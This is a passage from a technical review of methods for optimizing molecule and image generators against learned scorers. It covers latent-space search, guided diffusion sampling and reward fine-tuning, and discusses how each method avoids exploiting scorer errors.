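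Fan and colleagues therefore search only codes on the sphere of radius √d around the centre. They argue that this excludes few molecules, because many codes decode to the same molecule and at least one of them usually lies on the sphere. Their tests across several kinds of generator support this for valid designs. The search can still reach new designs because the code can point in any direction.

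The right radius is not obvious, however. In *Match the Geometry Before the Surrogate*, Průšek, Novozámský and Šroubek (2026) encoded about 249,000 molecules with a 256-dimensional VAE and found that the encoder's means lay about 8 from the centre, half of √d, which is 16. The difference may come from the encoder's noise. Kalinin proves that, in an ideally trained VAE with a flexible enough encoder, the noisy codes have an average squared length of d. If this VAE is close to that ideal, the noise adds about 192 to the means' average squared length of 64, so the decoder was trained on codes about 16 from the centre. Both radii would then have some justification.

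Průšek and colleagues tested the shell at the smaller radius, with only 30 measurements per search. They chose each new code either by scoring 2,048 random codes and taking the best, or by gradient ascent on the acquisition function, such as expected improvement. The table shows average results over 11 tasks, where higher is better.

| Search region | Best of 2,048 random codes | Gradient steps |
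|---|---|---|
| Shell | 0.423 | 0.400 |
| Box | 0.393 | 0.399 |

The shell helped when the search picked from random codes but made no clear difference when it climbed. Even with random codes, the shell beat the box on only three of nine other tasks, and it gave no detectable gain with a second VAE. Knowing where the codes lie can therefore help but doesn't guarantee a better search. A simple walk along the shell without any scorer reached 0.423 after 30 measurements, so in this benchmark the region mattered more than the scorer by the end.

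*Trust regions* restrict the search to a small box around the best code so far. The box moves when the search finds a better code, grows after repeated successes and shrinks after repeated failures. The search can move beyond the data in a series of short steps, with a measurement after each one. LOL-BO, from 2022, uses trust regions in latent space and also retrains the VAE.

In many dimensions, even a box with short sides can reach far from its centre. If it extends 0.5 either side of its centre in each of 256 dimensions, its corners are 8 from the centre, which is as far as the average encoded molecule lies from the origin. TuRBO, the standard trust-region method, averaged 0.379 in Průšek and colleagues' test, below the 0.412 of random search on the shell, but the difference was not statistically significant. Trust regions normally have hundreds or thousands of measurements in which to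 adjust, and the test doesn't show how they perform with more measurements.

### Retraining on good candidates

The methods above mostly search a fixed latent space. Good molecules may occupy little of that space if they are rare in the generator's training data. Tripp, Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato (2020), in *Sample-Efficient Optimization in the Latent Space of Deep Generative Models*, therefore retrain the VAE during the search and give more weight to molecules with high values. If 1 percent of the molecules are good and each gets 20 times the weight of any of the others, the good ones make up about 17 percent of the weighted data.

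Retraining also uses the candidates that the search has found and measured. The decoder learns to produce them, which brings similar and possibly better candidates into the latent space for the next round to start from. Weighted retraining is designed to move past the best candidate in the original data in this way. In a toy task of finding shapes with a large area, it introduced shapes with very large areas into the latent space.

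The improvement depends on new measurements. With a fixed dataset, the designer would have to weight new candidates by their predicted values, as design by adaptive sampling did when it failed on the protein task. Even with real measurements, retraining takes time, and a large network can overfit the few values available.

### Scoring molecules instead of codes

COWBOYS, the method of Moss and colleagues, keeps the VAE fixed but doesn't fit a scorer to its codes. Its scorer is a Gaussian process that compares molecules by counting their structural features. For two lists of counts m and m′, the similarity is

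m·m′ / (|m|² + |m′|² − m·m′).

For example, two molecules with counts (2, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 1) have a similarity of 4/(5 + 5 − 4), or 0.67. Distortions in the latent space don't affect this comparison.

COWBOYS also samples codes instead of looking for the one with the highest score. If h(z) is the most likely molecule for code z, it draws codes with probability proportional to

p(z) · P(f(h(z)) > f\*).

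The first factor is the prior, and the second is the scorer's estimate of the probability that the molecule is better than the best one so far. Conditioning by adaptive sampling uses the same rule with a different threshold, but COWBOYS measures the molecules it selects and refits the scorer after each round.

To sample, COWBOYS repeatedly proposes a new code

z′ = √(1 − b²) · z + b · ε,

where ε is a draw from the prior and b sets the size of the step. If z is √d from the centre, the average squared length of z′ is (1 − b²)d + b²d = d, so the proposals stay near the shell. With z + bε instead, each accepted step would add b²d to the squared length on average. In 128 dimensions with b = 0.1, 100 such steps would double it.

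Moss and colleagues compared COWBOYS with seven other methods on 25 molecular tasks, starting from 10 molecules and measuring 300 more. COWBOYS had the highest average score on 19 tasks, although many of the margins were small compared with the variation between runs. When they fitted the scorer to codes but kept the same sampling method, the score fell on 20 of the 25 tasks. Sampling from the decoder instead of taking the most likely molecule significantly lowered the score on 10 tasks, because the molecule measured then often differed from the one scored.

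On six tasks with 100 rounds of five measurements, COWBOYS also did better than methods that retrain their VAEs, though InvBO, one of these methods, sometimes matched it. However, COWBOYS decodes many more codes per measurement than an ordinary latent search, and its scorer becomes too slow with tens of thousands of measurements. It also needs a good way to compare candidates, although erasing each feature count used in the comparison with a probability of 10 percent significantly lowered the score on only three tasks.

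COWBOYS did poorly on plain logP, averaging 10.7, while a search along random lines in the latent space averaged 19.5. This may be because COWBOYS stays near the prior, while the score can keep rising far from ordinary molecules. A drug designer might prefer the lower result, for the reason Griffiths and Hernández-Lobato give. But if the designer did want a high score, COWBOYS would have missed much of the available improvement.

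How far COWBOYS can go beyond the data depends on what its VAE generates. The limit on conditioning by adaptive sampling applies here too. If one in 1,000 draws from the VAE would be an improvement according to the scorer, a molecule that the VAE produces once in a billion draws can appear at most once in a million COWBOYS samples. Each new best score usually makes further improvements rarer, which raises this limit, but COWBOYS still can't propose a molecule that no latent code produces.

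## Steering diffusion sampling with a reward

A decoder produces a candidate in one pass, so a latent-space search can only choose the decoder's input code. Diffusion and flow models build a candidate over many small steps, and a reward can influence each step. The designer can steer sampling this way without retraining the model and can use a different reward for each task.

### How diffusion and flow models produce samples

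A diffusion model learns to reverse the gradual addition of noise. Jiao, Chen and Li (2025), in *Towards a unified framework for guided diffusion models*, describe the standard procedure. Each training example X₀ goes through N steps,

Xₙ = √(1 − βₙ) Xₙ₋₁ + √βₙ Wₙ,

where Wₙ is fresh Gaussian noise and βₙ is small. If every βₙ is 0.02, less than 1 percent of the original signal remains after 500 steps. A network learns sₙ(x), the gradient of the log density of the noisy data at step n, which points towards more probable candidates. Sampling starts from pure noise and works backwards:

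Yₙ₋₁ = (Yₙ + βₙsₙ(Yₙ))/√(1 − βₙ) + √βₙ Zₙ, with Zₙ fresh noise.

Researchers call sₙ the score, but it is unrelated to a scorer's predictions, so this section calls it the *denoising direction*.

In a flow model, time t runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (a finished sample). Training mixes noise and data as x_t = (1 − t)·noise + t·data, and the network learns a velocity, which is the average of data minus noise at each x_t. The sampler draws random noise once and then follows the velocity to t = 1.

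### The target and exact guidance

Let p(x) be the model's own distribution and r(x) the reward. The usual target is proportional to p(x)·exp(λr(x)), which is the reward tilt with λ = 1/β. It is the distribution q that maximizes

E_q[r] − (1/λ) KL(q ‖ p).

To see why, let q(x) = w(x)p(x). The objective is then 1/λ times the average of w(λr − ln w) under p. Because w must average 1 under p, the derivative of w(λr − ln w) with respect to w, which is λr − ln w − 1, has the same value for every x at the maximum. Therefore w is proportional to exp(λr).

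Sampling from this target requires knowing how promising each unfinished sample is. The exact measure is the expected exponentiated reward of the finished sample X₁,

h_t(x) = E[exp(λr(X₁)) | X_t = x].

If an unfinished image is equally likely to end with a reward of 0 or 2, and λ is 1, then h is (e⁰ + e²)/2, or about 4.2. Exact guidance adds ((1 − t)/t) ∇ln h_t(x) to the velocity, which moves the sample towards points where h is higher.

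Computing h exactly requires averaging over every possible finished sample at each step. *Are we really tilting?* (Dandapanthula and Boffi, 2026) cites proofs that sampling from the exact tilt is NP-hard even for some quadratic rewards, so no efficient method is likely to work in all cases.

Jiao and colleagues instead train a network to supply the guidance, which is the difference between the denoising directions for the original data and for data reweighted by reward. If the weights are exp(λr), this difference equals ∇ln h. The designer can change the strength of the guidance without retraining. Jiao and colleagues prove that adding the guidance raises the expected reward, but this doesn't show that the samples follow the target distribution.

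### The one-sample shortcut

Most methods estimate h during sampling by drawing k possible finished samples and averaging exp(λr) over them. To save time, k is often 1. The logarithm then cancels the exponential, so the guidance is the gradient of λr at one possible finished sample. Over many steps, this gives every possible finished sample equal weight, whereas exact guidance gives more weight to those with high rewards.

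Dandapanthula and Boffi work out what this does when the data follow a normal distribution and the reward is −(x − a)². Final samples near a have high rewards and small reward gradients. Exact guidance gives these samples more weight, so it pulls more gently towards a. For data with variance 1, the table shows how far each method moves the mean from μ towards a, and the variance of the resulting samples.

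| λ | Exact: move, variance | One sample: move, variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 17%, 0.83 | 19%, 0.82 |
| 1 | 67%, 0.33 | 108%, 0.135 |
| 3 | 86%, 0.14 | 126%, 0.0025 |

With weak guidance, the shortcut is nearly exact. At λ = 1, its samples overshoot a on average and have well under half the correct variance. If μ is 0 and a is 3, the average reward is −10 without guidance, −1.33 under the exact target and −0.19 with the shortcut. The shortcut gets this higher reward by moving further from the unguided distribution, with a KL divergence of 5.8 nats instead of 2.2.

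The shortcut optimizes the reward harder than the designer asked. This exploits no errors here, because the reward is perfectly accurate. But if the designer had chosen λ to guard against errors in a learned reward, the shortcut would give much less protection than λ implies.

Lowering λ helps but doesn't fully correct the result. In the example, the shortcut with λ = 0.55 gives the correct variance of 0.33 but moves the mean 77 percent of the way instead of 67. Another method, flow map reward guidance, uses the endpoint the sampler would reach without further guidance. At λ = 1, it moves the mean 96 percent of the way without overshooting, but its variance is only 0.002, so the samples have almost no variety.

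### Extra samples and reward damping

Fixing this by drawing more possible finishes takes a lot of computation. Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that, in the normal case, using k finishes instead of one moves each final sample by at most a constant times √(ln k), because even the most favourable of k normal draws lies only about √(2 ln k) standard deviations from the mean. Doubling the limit on this movement from its value at k = 8 would take 4,096 finishes. The error grows in proportion to the distance between μ and a, so the required k grows exponentially when a is far away.

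Their alternative, *reward damping*, keeps one finish and weakens the guidance early in sampling, when the finished sample is still uncertain. It replaces λ with

λ_t = λ/(1 + 2λv_t), where v_t = σ²(1 − t)²/((1 − t)² + t²σ²).

Here σ² is the variance of the data and v_t is the remaining variance of the finished sample. With σ and λ both 1, the strength rises from 1/3 at the start to 1/2 at the midpoint and 1 at the end. This strength exactly corrects the guidance for normal data with equal variance in every direction. For other data, the designer has to tune σ.

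One test of damping used FLUX.1, a 12-billion-parameter model that generates images from text. The first reward was higher for images that were bright inside a circle and dark elsewhere. Ordinary guidance removed the welder specified in the prompt, while damped guidance kept the welder and still achieved a high reward. With a reward for blueness, ordinary guidance removed an artist and the candles around her, and damped guidance kept them. Damping matched or beat eight-sample guidance in these examples with about an eighth of the compute per step.

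The evidence is mostly a few example images per prompt, with σ adjusted for some prompts. The timing of the damping may also matter less than the theory implies. At the common settings λ = 100 and σ = 0.1, the strength is 33 at the start, 34 at the midpoint and only 48 at t = 0.9. The experiments applied guidance in just five steps, beginning near the start, so the damped runs may have closely resembled runs with a constant λ of about 34.

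### Choosing between separate modes

Data often form several clusters, or *modes*, with little between them. Suppose an unfinished sample has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in a distant mode where λr is higher by 10. Since exp(10) is about 22,000, that mode contributes about 22 times as much to h as all the other finishes, and exact guidance pulls strongly towards it. The one-sample shortcut draws a finish from that mode only about once in 1,000 tries and gives it no extra weight.

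Dandapanthula and Boffi analyse an extreme case with two equally common modes, one on each side of zero. The reward is constant on each side and lower by R on the negative side. Its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so guidance from any finite number of finishes has no effect, and half the samples end in the lower-reward mode. Under the exact target, the share in the higher-reward mode is 1/(1 + exp(−λR)).

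Best-of-n sampling picks the better mode with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁿ. In a simulation with λR = 5, where the target share for the better mode is 99.3 percent, one-sample guidance chose that mode 50.2 percent of the time, best-of-4 93.1 percent and best-of-8 99.6 percent.

However, best-of-n uses only the ranking of the rewards. If λR were 0.1, the target share would be 52 percent, but best-of-8 would still pick the better mode 99.6 percent of the time.

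Dandapanthula and Boffi prompted FLUX.1 for a diner with a neon sign containing the word "ECLIPSE". The reward came from a vision-language model's estimate of the probability that the word was clearly readable. The table gives the average estimate over 20 images per method.

| Guidance | Single image | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| One sample | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| Eight samples | 0.78 | 0.91 |
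| One sample, damped | 0.83 | 0.91 |

The paper attributes the poor result of one-sample guidance to reward hacking. But the reward itself fell, so this was a failure to optimize, not exploitation in the sense used in this report. Choosing the best of 16 images improved the results of every method and left almost no difference between them. Unguided images also take less time to generate, so best-of-16 without guidance was the more efficient choice here.

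### Rewards on unfinished samples

The reward model can also be wrong about the samples it scores during guidance. Many methods apply it to the average of the possible finished images, because a standard formula computes this average from the denoising direction in one step. If an unfinished image could become either a cat or a dog, the average is a blur of both. A reward model trained on finished images has few such blurs in its training data, so its gradient there may steer sampling poorly.

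Nguyen, Blondé and Kalousis (2026), in *Stein Diffusion Guidance*, correct these estimates before using the reward. Their method, SDG, generates a group of samples together, and each step has four parts:

1. Compute the average finish for each unfinished sample.
2. Move these estimates towards probable finishes, while pushing similar ones apart so that they don't all become alike.
3. Add noise to return them to the current noise level.
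4. Compute the average finishes again and follow the reward's gradient.

They tested SDG on designing small molecules that bind to proteins. A molecule counted as a hit if it was drug-like, easy to synthesize and unlike any training molecule, and if a docking program predicted that it would bind more strongly than the median known active molecule. The table gives the percentage of molecules that were hits for each of four proteins.

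| Method | Fa7 | 5ht1b | Jak2 | Parp1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.37 | 4.67 | 1.17 | 1.93 |
| Guidance without correction | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| Correction without step 2 | 0.96 | 21.72 | 8.72 | 7.93 |
| Full SDG | 1.16 | 22.69 | 9.17 | 8.78 |

Uncorrected guidance did worse than no guidance. For Jak2, the reward models' estimates became highly unreliable, and the molecules were less drug-like and harder to make. This is exploitation, and it happened even though the generator was trained on real molecules. The correction made the estimates more accurate and the molecules more realistic.

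Most of the benefit remains without step 2, the part that gives the method its name. Estimating the finished sample, adding noise and estimating again is enough to move samples back towards the distribution the generator learned. The full method does somewhat better, but on this task it takes 85 percent longer to run than uncorrected guidance.

SDG also favours rare molecules by weakening the pull towards high-density regions, which is the opposite of a density penalty. Turning this off lowered the share of hits for all four proteins, for example from 22.7 to 21.3 percent on 5ht1b. A search may gain from exploring sparse regions if something else keeps its candidates realistic. However, the hit criteria required novelty, which favours a method that moves away from the training data.

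On images, the correction sometimes increased the reward but made the images less realistic. Nguyen and colleagues guided a model towards a chosen class, such as airplanes, and measured realism by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the features of generated and real images; a lower FID is better. The correction raised the share of images in the right class from 48.2 to 54.0 percent, but worsened the FID from 89.5 to 105.4. When the task was to sharpen blurred images, the correction improved both accuracy and FID.

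### Resampling promising samples

SDG lets its samples influence one another but keeps all of them, whereas *sequential Monte Carlo* copies some and drops others. It runs many unfinished samples, called particles, and stops at intervals to estimate h for each. The higher a particle's estimate, the more copies it gets on average. For example, four particles with estimates of 1, 1, 2 and 4 get an average of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 2 copies. At the next stop, each particle's weight is its new estimate divided by its old one. The last weight uses the finished sample's actual reward in place of the new estimate.

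These ratios multiply to exp(λr), so errors in the intermediate estimates cancel. With enough particles, the samples follow the exact target distribution. The method needs no gradient, so it works on the two-mode example above, and it splits the particles between the modes according to the size of the reward difference. With λR = 0.1, about 52 percent of the particles end in the better mode, which matches the target.

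Steering reduces the diversity of the samples. If the rewards of the model's samples are normally distributed with standard deviation s, weighting 1,000 finished samples by exp(λr) leaves the equivalent of 1,000·exp(−λ²s²) equally weighted ones, which is about 18 when λs is 2. Resampling in stages puts more computation into promising particles, but many of the final samples then descend from the same few ancestors. If the early estimates of h are poor, the method may drop a particle that would have finished well. It also can't correct a reward model that overrates finished samples, because its target distribution includes that error.

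### Searching over the noise or the trajectory

A search can also treat the whole sampling process as a function and adjust its inputs. Direct noise optimization (DNO) does this by gradient ascent on the random noise, using the reward of the finished image. The model still produces every image, as a decoder does in latent-space search. But each gradient has to pass back through every sampling step, which took about 427 seconds per image in one test.

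Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Trajectory Optimization for Inference-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, avoid this by also adjusting the network's outputs. At each step, the network predicts the noise ε in the image, and the sampler removes some of it. Direct trajectory optimization (DTO) works as follows:

1. Generate an image normally and record the starting noise and every ε.
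2. Change all of them a little in the direction that raises the reward. The gradient passes through the sampler's simple formula, not the network.
3. Sample again. At each step, get the network's new prediction ε′ and use ε′ + c(ε − ε′).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times and keep the image with the highest reward.

The pull-back towards the network's prediction in step 3 is essential. In many samplers, the finished image is a weighted sum of the starting noise and the predictions. Without the pull-back, changing all of these terms has the same effect as changing the finished image directly, and the network no longer keeps the result realistic. Zhang and colleagues raise c from 0 to 0.5 over the first half of sampling and then set it to 1, so the pull-back acts only in the first half.

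The DTO tests used Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 400 prompts. The reward was HPSv2, a model that predicts which images people prefer. The search did not use VQAScore, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, or ImageReward, another model of human preferences.

| Method | HPSv2 (optimized) | VQAScore | ImageReward | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 23.5 | 70.4 | 0.02 | 135 |
| Best of 10 | 27.5 | 76.9 | 0.57 | – |
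| DNO | 33.7 | 76.7 | 0.59 | – |
| DTO without pull-back | 44.5 | 71.4 | −0.04 | 236 |
| DTO | 40.8 | 79.2 | 0.70 | 131 |

Without the pull-back, the optimized reward nearly doubled while ImageReward fell and realism got much worse. The pull-back kept 82 percent of the gain in HPSv2 and returned FID to about its original level. Zhang and colleagues prove a lower limit on how much the reward changes each round, but note that the theorem doesn't show the images stay realistic.

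Much of the remaining gain in HPSv2 may still come from exploiting the scorer. DTO raised HPSv2 by 17.3 points and best-of-10 raised it by 4.0, but the two methods were much closer on VQAScore and ImageReward. On the newer Stable Diffusion 3, DTO reached an HPSv2 of 43.8, against 32.1 for best-of-10, but its advantages on VQAScore and ImageReward were not statistically significant. When the reward on that model was CLIPScore, which measures how well image and text match, DTO raised CLIPScore from 29.5 to 45.6 but left HPSv2 at 29.7, while best-of-10 raised HPSv2 slightly.

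Human ratings suggest a real but modest improvement. Two people rated 50 Stable Diffusion 1.5 images per method from 1 to 5, and the averages were 3.00 without search, 3.31 for best-of-10, 3.33 for DNO and 3.60 for DTO. DTO took about 17 seconds per image and best-of-10 about 6. Best-of-20, which takes about as long as DTO, reached 0.64 on ImageReward, compared with 0.70 for DTO. The tests used one image per prompt, so they don't measure how much DTO reduces variety among images for the same prompt.

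## Fine-tuning diffusion models on a reward

Steering runs the unchanged pretrained network at every step, so its denoising still helps keep samples realistic. Fine-tuning changes the network's weights. Sampling then takes no more compute than before, but it no longer uses the original network. Only a penalty for departing from the original, a short training run or a small update limits how far the fine-tuned network moves from it.

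*Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (2024) contrasts reward fine-tuning with standard fine-tuning, which retrains a model on new examples with the same loss as pretraining. In reward fine-tuning, the model generates its own samples, a scorer rates them, and training changes the weights to raise the scores. This is a search over weights, and like other searches, it can exploit the scorer.

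The usual objective is to maximize expected reward minus a KL penalty, with strength β, for departing from the pretrained model's distribution, p_ref. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025) notes that the solution is the reward tilt of p_ref. Without the penalty, any distribution that produces only the highest-scoring samples is optimal.

Many noisy paths lead to the same image, which makes the KL divergence between finished samples hard to compute. Most methods therefore penalize each denoising step. If both models' steps are normal with the same standard deviation σ, a step with mean m instead of m_ref costs

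‖m − m_ref‖² / (2σ²).

The average total over a path is the KL divergence between the two models' whole paths, which is at least as large as the divergence between their finished samples.

### Policy gradients

DDPO, a method from 2023, treats denoising as a series of decisions. The state is the noisy image, the action is the slightly cleaner image that follows, and the only reward comes at the end. Training follows the average of

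(r(x₀) − b) · Σ ∇ ln p(x_{t−1} | x_t),

where x₀ is the finished image, the sum runs over the steps, and b is a baseline such as the average reward. If an image scores above the baseline, the update makes every step on its path more likely. This needs only the reward's value, so it works with rewards that have no gradient, such as a count of the objects in an image.

DDPO's basic objective has no penalty, so it targets the maximum reward, and only early stopping keeps the model near its starting point. DPOK, also from 2023, adds the penalty at each step, so its target is approximately the reward tilt. According to *DLPO* (2024), which fine-tunes speech models, DPOK's penalty reduced overfitting to the reward and helped preserve the original model's abilities.

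### Differentiating through the sampler

If the reward is differentiable, training can pass its gradient back through the sampling steps to the diffusion model's weights. DRaFT does this for the whole chain or, to save memory, for only the last few steps. ReFL predicts the finished image from one late step and passes the gradient through only that step. These updates use more information than a single reward value per image, but they follow the scorer's gradient directly, as plain gradient ascent does in offline design.

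The target still depends on the objective. Without a penalty, it is the maximum reward, as with DDPO. Cutting the gradient short ignores how early steps affect the result through later ones. This changes how training approaches the target, but it doesn't add a penalty.

### Stochastic control and the noise schedule

*Stochastic Control for Fine-tuning Diffusion Models* (2024) treats the change to the network as a control, chosen to maximize the final reward minus a KL penalty accumulated during sampling. The solution may differ from the reward tilt if the starting noise influences the finished image.

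For example, suppose that a sampler starts from noise A or noise B with equal probability, and that the chosen β should make good images nine times as likely relative to bad ones. Fine-tuning can change the sampler's steps but not how often A and B occur.

| Starting noise | Good images before | Good images after |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 98.8% |
| B | 10% | 50% |
| Average | 50% | 74.4% |

The reward tilt would give 90 percent good images, since the pretrained model produces good and bad ones equally often. The controlled sampler reaches only 74.4 percent because it can't move probability from B to A. If the starting noise completely determined the image, the share of good images would stay at 50 percent.

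Adjoint matching, published in 2025, removes this bias with a *memoryless* noise schedule, which adds enough noise during sampling, especially early on, to make the finished image independent of the starting noise. With this schedule, both A and B in the example would lead to good images half the time before training and 90 percent of the time afterwards. A schedule with less noise may give the wrong target in fine-tuning even if it produces fine images from the pretrained model.

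The method generates an image, computes the reward's gradient at that image, and propagates it backwards through the generation steps to find how a change at each step would affect the reward. It then trains the network's velocity to match a target based on these gradients. At the optimum, the finished samples follow the reward tilt, which still includes any errors in the scorer.

### Conservative fine-tuning with two penalties

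Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Model-Based Optimization and Generative Modeling via Conservative Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, addressed this problem for scorers trained on a fixed dataset. Their method, BRAID, subtracts an uncertainty estimate ĝ from the predicted reward r̂ and also penalizes departures from the pretrained model. The target is proportional to

p_pre(x) · exp((r̂(x) − ĝ(x))/α),

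where p_pre is the pretrained distribution and α is the strength of the KL penalty. One version gets ĝ from a Gaussian process on the scorer's last-layer features. The other uses the lowest prediction from three scorers trained on resampled data.

Both penalties are useful because, as in latent-space search, the generator and the scorer are trained on different data. The KL penalty discourages invalid DNA sequences, for example, but allows valid ones unlike those the scorer was trained on. The uncertainty penalty discourages such unfamiliar sequences, but it may miss an invalid sequence if the scorers give it similar scores.

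Suppose α is 0.1 and there are three kinds of design.

| Design | Share under p_pre | r̂ | ĝ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid and well measured | about 50% | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| Valid but poorly measured | about 50% | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Invalid | 0.0001% | 1.0 | 0.1 |

With only the KL penalty, 98 percent of the generated designs are poorly measured. With only the uncertainty penalty, the search picks the invalid design, which has the highest penalized score, 0.9. With both penalties, 82 percent of the generated designs are well measured and less than 0.01 percent are invalid.

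Uehara and colleagues also bound the regret. If ĝ is at least as large as the scorer's error on every valid design and training reaches the optimum, their proof implies that for any rival distribution π,

E_π[r] − E_BRAID[r] ≤ α KL(π ‖ p_pre) + 2E_π[ĝ].

The first term accounts for the loss from staying near the pretrained model. The second comes from the same argument as the bound for lower confidence bounds. BRAID is therefore guaranteed to do nearly as well as any other model whose outputs resemble the pretrained model's and for which the scorer is accurate.

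The experiments used about 700,000 DNA sequences and 300,000 RNA sequences with measured activity. Uehara and colleagues trained one network on part of each dataset to stand in for the true objective. They removed the best 5 percent of DNA sequences and the best 40 percent of RNA sequences from the rest, then trained the scorers on what remained. Both versions of BRAID produced better sequences than fine-tuning without the uncertainty penalty, and better than two methods that generate samples conditioned on a high value.

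They also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 to generate attractive images. The usual aesthetic predictor scored nearly identical images highly even when they ignored the prompt, so for evaluation they gave a score of zero to any image without the requested object. Without the uncertainty penalty, the learned reward rose quickly, but some images no longer matched their prompts. BRAID scored higher on the corrected measure.

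These tests show the value of the uncertainty penalty more clearly than the value of combining it with the KL penalty. The methods with and without the uncertainty penalty used the same KL weight α, and no main experiment removed the KL penalty. In the sequence tests α was 0.001, so a gain of 0.01 in the penalized reward offset 10 nats of divergence. Uehara and colleagues also chose the penalty strengths using a limited number of queries to the true objective, which a designer with only offline data could not do.

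### Penalizing only the most uncertain samples

A KL penalty on every sample also holds back improvements the scorer has judged correctly. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, therefore apply it only where the reward looks suspicious. For each image they compute

U = w(trained reward) − average of w(other rewards),

where w is the share of the batch that the image beats on a given reward. The other rewards come from two existing models, one for aesthetics and one, ImageReward, for human preferences. An image that beats 95 percent of the batch on the trained reward but only 20 and 30 percent on the other two has U = 0.70. GARDO begins by penalizing the 10 percent of images with the highest U, then adjusts this share slightly as average uncertainty rises or falls. It stayed near 10 percent.

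This gate does not catch images that all three rewards overrate, just as an ensemble does not catch errors that its members share. The penalty may still affect more than a tenth of the output, because the same weights generate every image.

GARDO also periodically replaces the reference model with a copy of the current one. When an image's reward is above average for its prompt, GARDO multiplies the image's advantage (its reward relative to the other images for that prompt) by its distance from the most similar of those images. Near-duplicates therefore get little advantage, and below-average images get no benefit from being unusual.

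The main tests used two rewards to fine-tune Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. GenEval checks whether an image has the right objects, numbers, colours and positions, and OCR checks the accuracy of text in the image. The table shows results after 2,000 training steps on GenEval and 600 on OCR. HPSv3 is a model of human preferences that was not used in training.

| Method | GenEval | HPSv3 | Diversity | OCR | HPSv3 | Diversity |
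|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.8 | 0.58 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| No penalty | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.9 | 0.92 | 8.32 | 19.4 |
| Penalty on every image | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.7 | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.3 |
| GARDO without diversity term | 0.95 | 8.61 | 20.0 | 0.91 | 9.22 | 19.9 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.6 |

Without a penalty, both trained rewards rose while HPSv3 and diversity fell. This happened even though the runs used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

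GARDO scored about the same on the rewards it was trained on, with much less damage. On GenEval it avoided 85 percent of the fall in HPSv3, but its HPSv3 score still ended below the starting model's and well below that of the run that penalized every image. Much of GARDO's advantage came from the diversity term. The table does not separate the effect of the gate from that of the moving reference.

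He and colleagues also report held-out gains on the aesthetic and ImageReward models, but these are weaker evidence because GARDO uses both models to decide which images to penalize.

The table compares runs after equal training, not at equal reward, so the run with a penalty on every image might have lost quality by the time it reached 0.95. In a test with another training algorithm, DiffusionNFT, GARDO had both higher reward and higher quality. It reached a GenEval of 0.95 and an HPSv3 of 12.17 after 400 steps, while the run with a penalty on every image reached 0.90 and 10.04 after 1,200 steps. But diversity was about a third below the starting model in both runs, at 14.6 with GARDO and 13.7 with the penalty on every image.

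Training with GARDO also enabled the model to produce images that the starting model almost never produced. After training on prompts for one to nine objects, the model drew ten objects correctly 38 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent for the starting model and 28 percent for a model trained without a penalty.

### Whether a moving reference limits total drift

GARDO resets its reference when the KL loss exceeds 0.0001 or after 100 steps. A run of 2,000 steps therefore has at least 20 resets. Each reset removes the penalty that has built up, so exceeding the threshold lets the model move further instead of stopping it.

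To see the effect, suppose a method penalizes every sample and finishes optimizing before each reset. The first stage produces a distribution proportional to p_ref·exp(r/β), which becomes the next reference. The second stage multiplies it by exp(r/β) again. After K stages the result is proportional to

p_ref(x) · exp(K·r(x)/β).

This is the reward tilt with β divided by K, so twenty stages with β = 0.04 have the same target as a single stage with β = 0.002. With enough stages, the model produces only the highest-scoring samples.

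Even if each fine-tuning stage keeps the model close to the previous stage, the final model can end up far from the original. For example, if each stage shifts the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1 by δ, the KL divergence between consecutive stages is δ²/2. After 20 shifts in the same direction, the KL divergence from the original is 200δ², which is 400 times as large.

A moving reference therefore limits how fast the model changes but not how far it drifts from the original. GARDO resets its reference before training converges, so the model drifts less than the first calculation implies, but the total still depends on the length of training. When He and colleagues extended the OCR run from 600 to 1,400 steps, the trained reward rose from 0.92 to 0.96, while HPSv3 fell from 9.75 to 9.51 and diversity from 21.6 to 21.0. These losses were small, but the reset rule doesn't prevent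 them from continuing. Limiting total drift requires either keeping a second penalty tied to the original model or measuring the distance from that model and stopping training when it gets too large.

### Regularizing the distribution of outputs

Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, argue that the usual penalty makes the wrong comparison. It compares the outputs of the fine-tuned and original networks at each noisy image, so it can penalize a change in the path even if the distribution of finished images stays the same. Penalizing the KL divergence between the distributions of finished images can also do little to preserve variety. If a model collapses from 100 equally common kinds of image to one, the divergence is only ln 100, or 4.6 nats.

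Their method, published in October 2026, keeps the usual penalty and adds a bonus to each image's reward. In the version that needs no separate image encoder, the bonus is a multiple of

average distance to the fine-tuned model's images − average distance to the pretrained model's images.

The first term rewards images that differ from what the model now produces, and the second penalizes images that differ from what the pretrained model produced. Suppose the pretrained model makes two kinds of image equally often, at positions 0 and 1 on a line, and the fine-tuned model makes the second kind 90 percent of the time. If distance is measured along the line, an image at 0 gets a bonus of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and one at 1 gets 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4. An image at 3, which neither model makes, gets 2.1 − 2.5 = −0.4, so differing from the current output is not enough to earn a positive bonus. The bonus is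 zero everywhere when the two models' distributions match.

A second version compares the means and covariances of image features (the Fréchet distance). A third rewards the fine-tuned model only for producing images that differ from one another, as measured by a perceptual metric called DreamSim.

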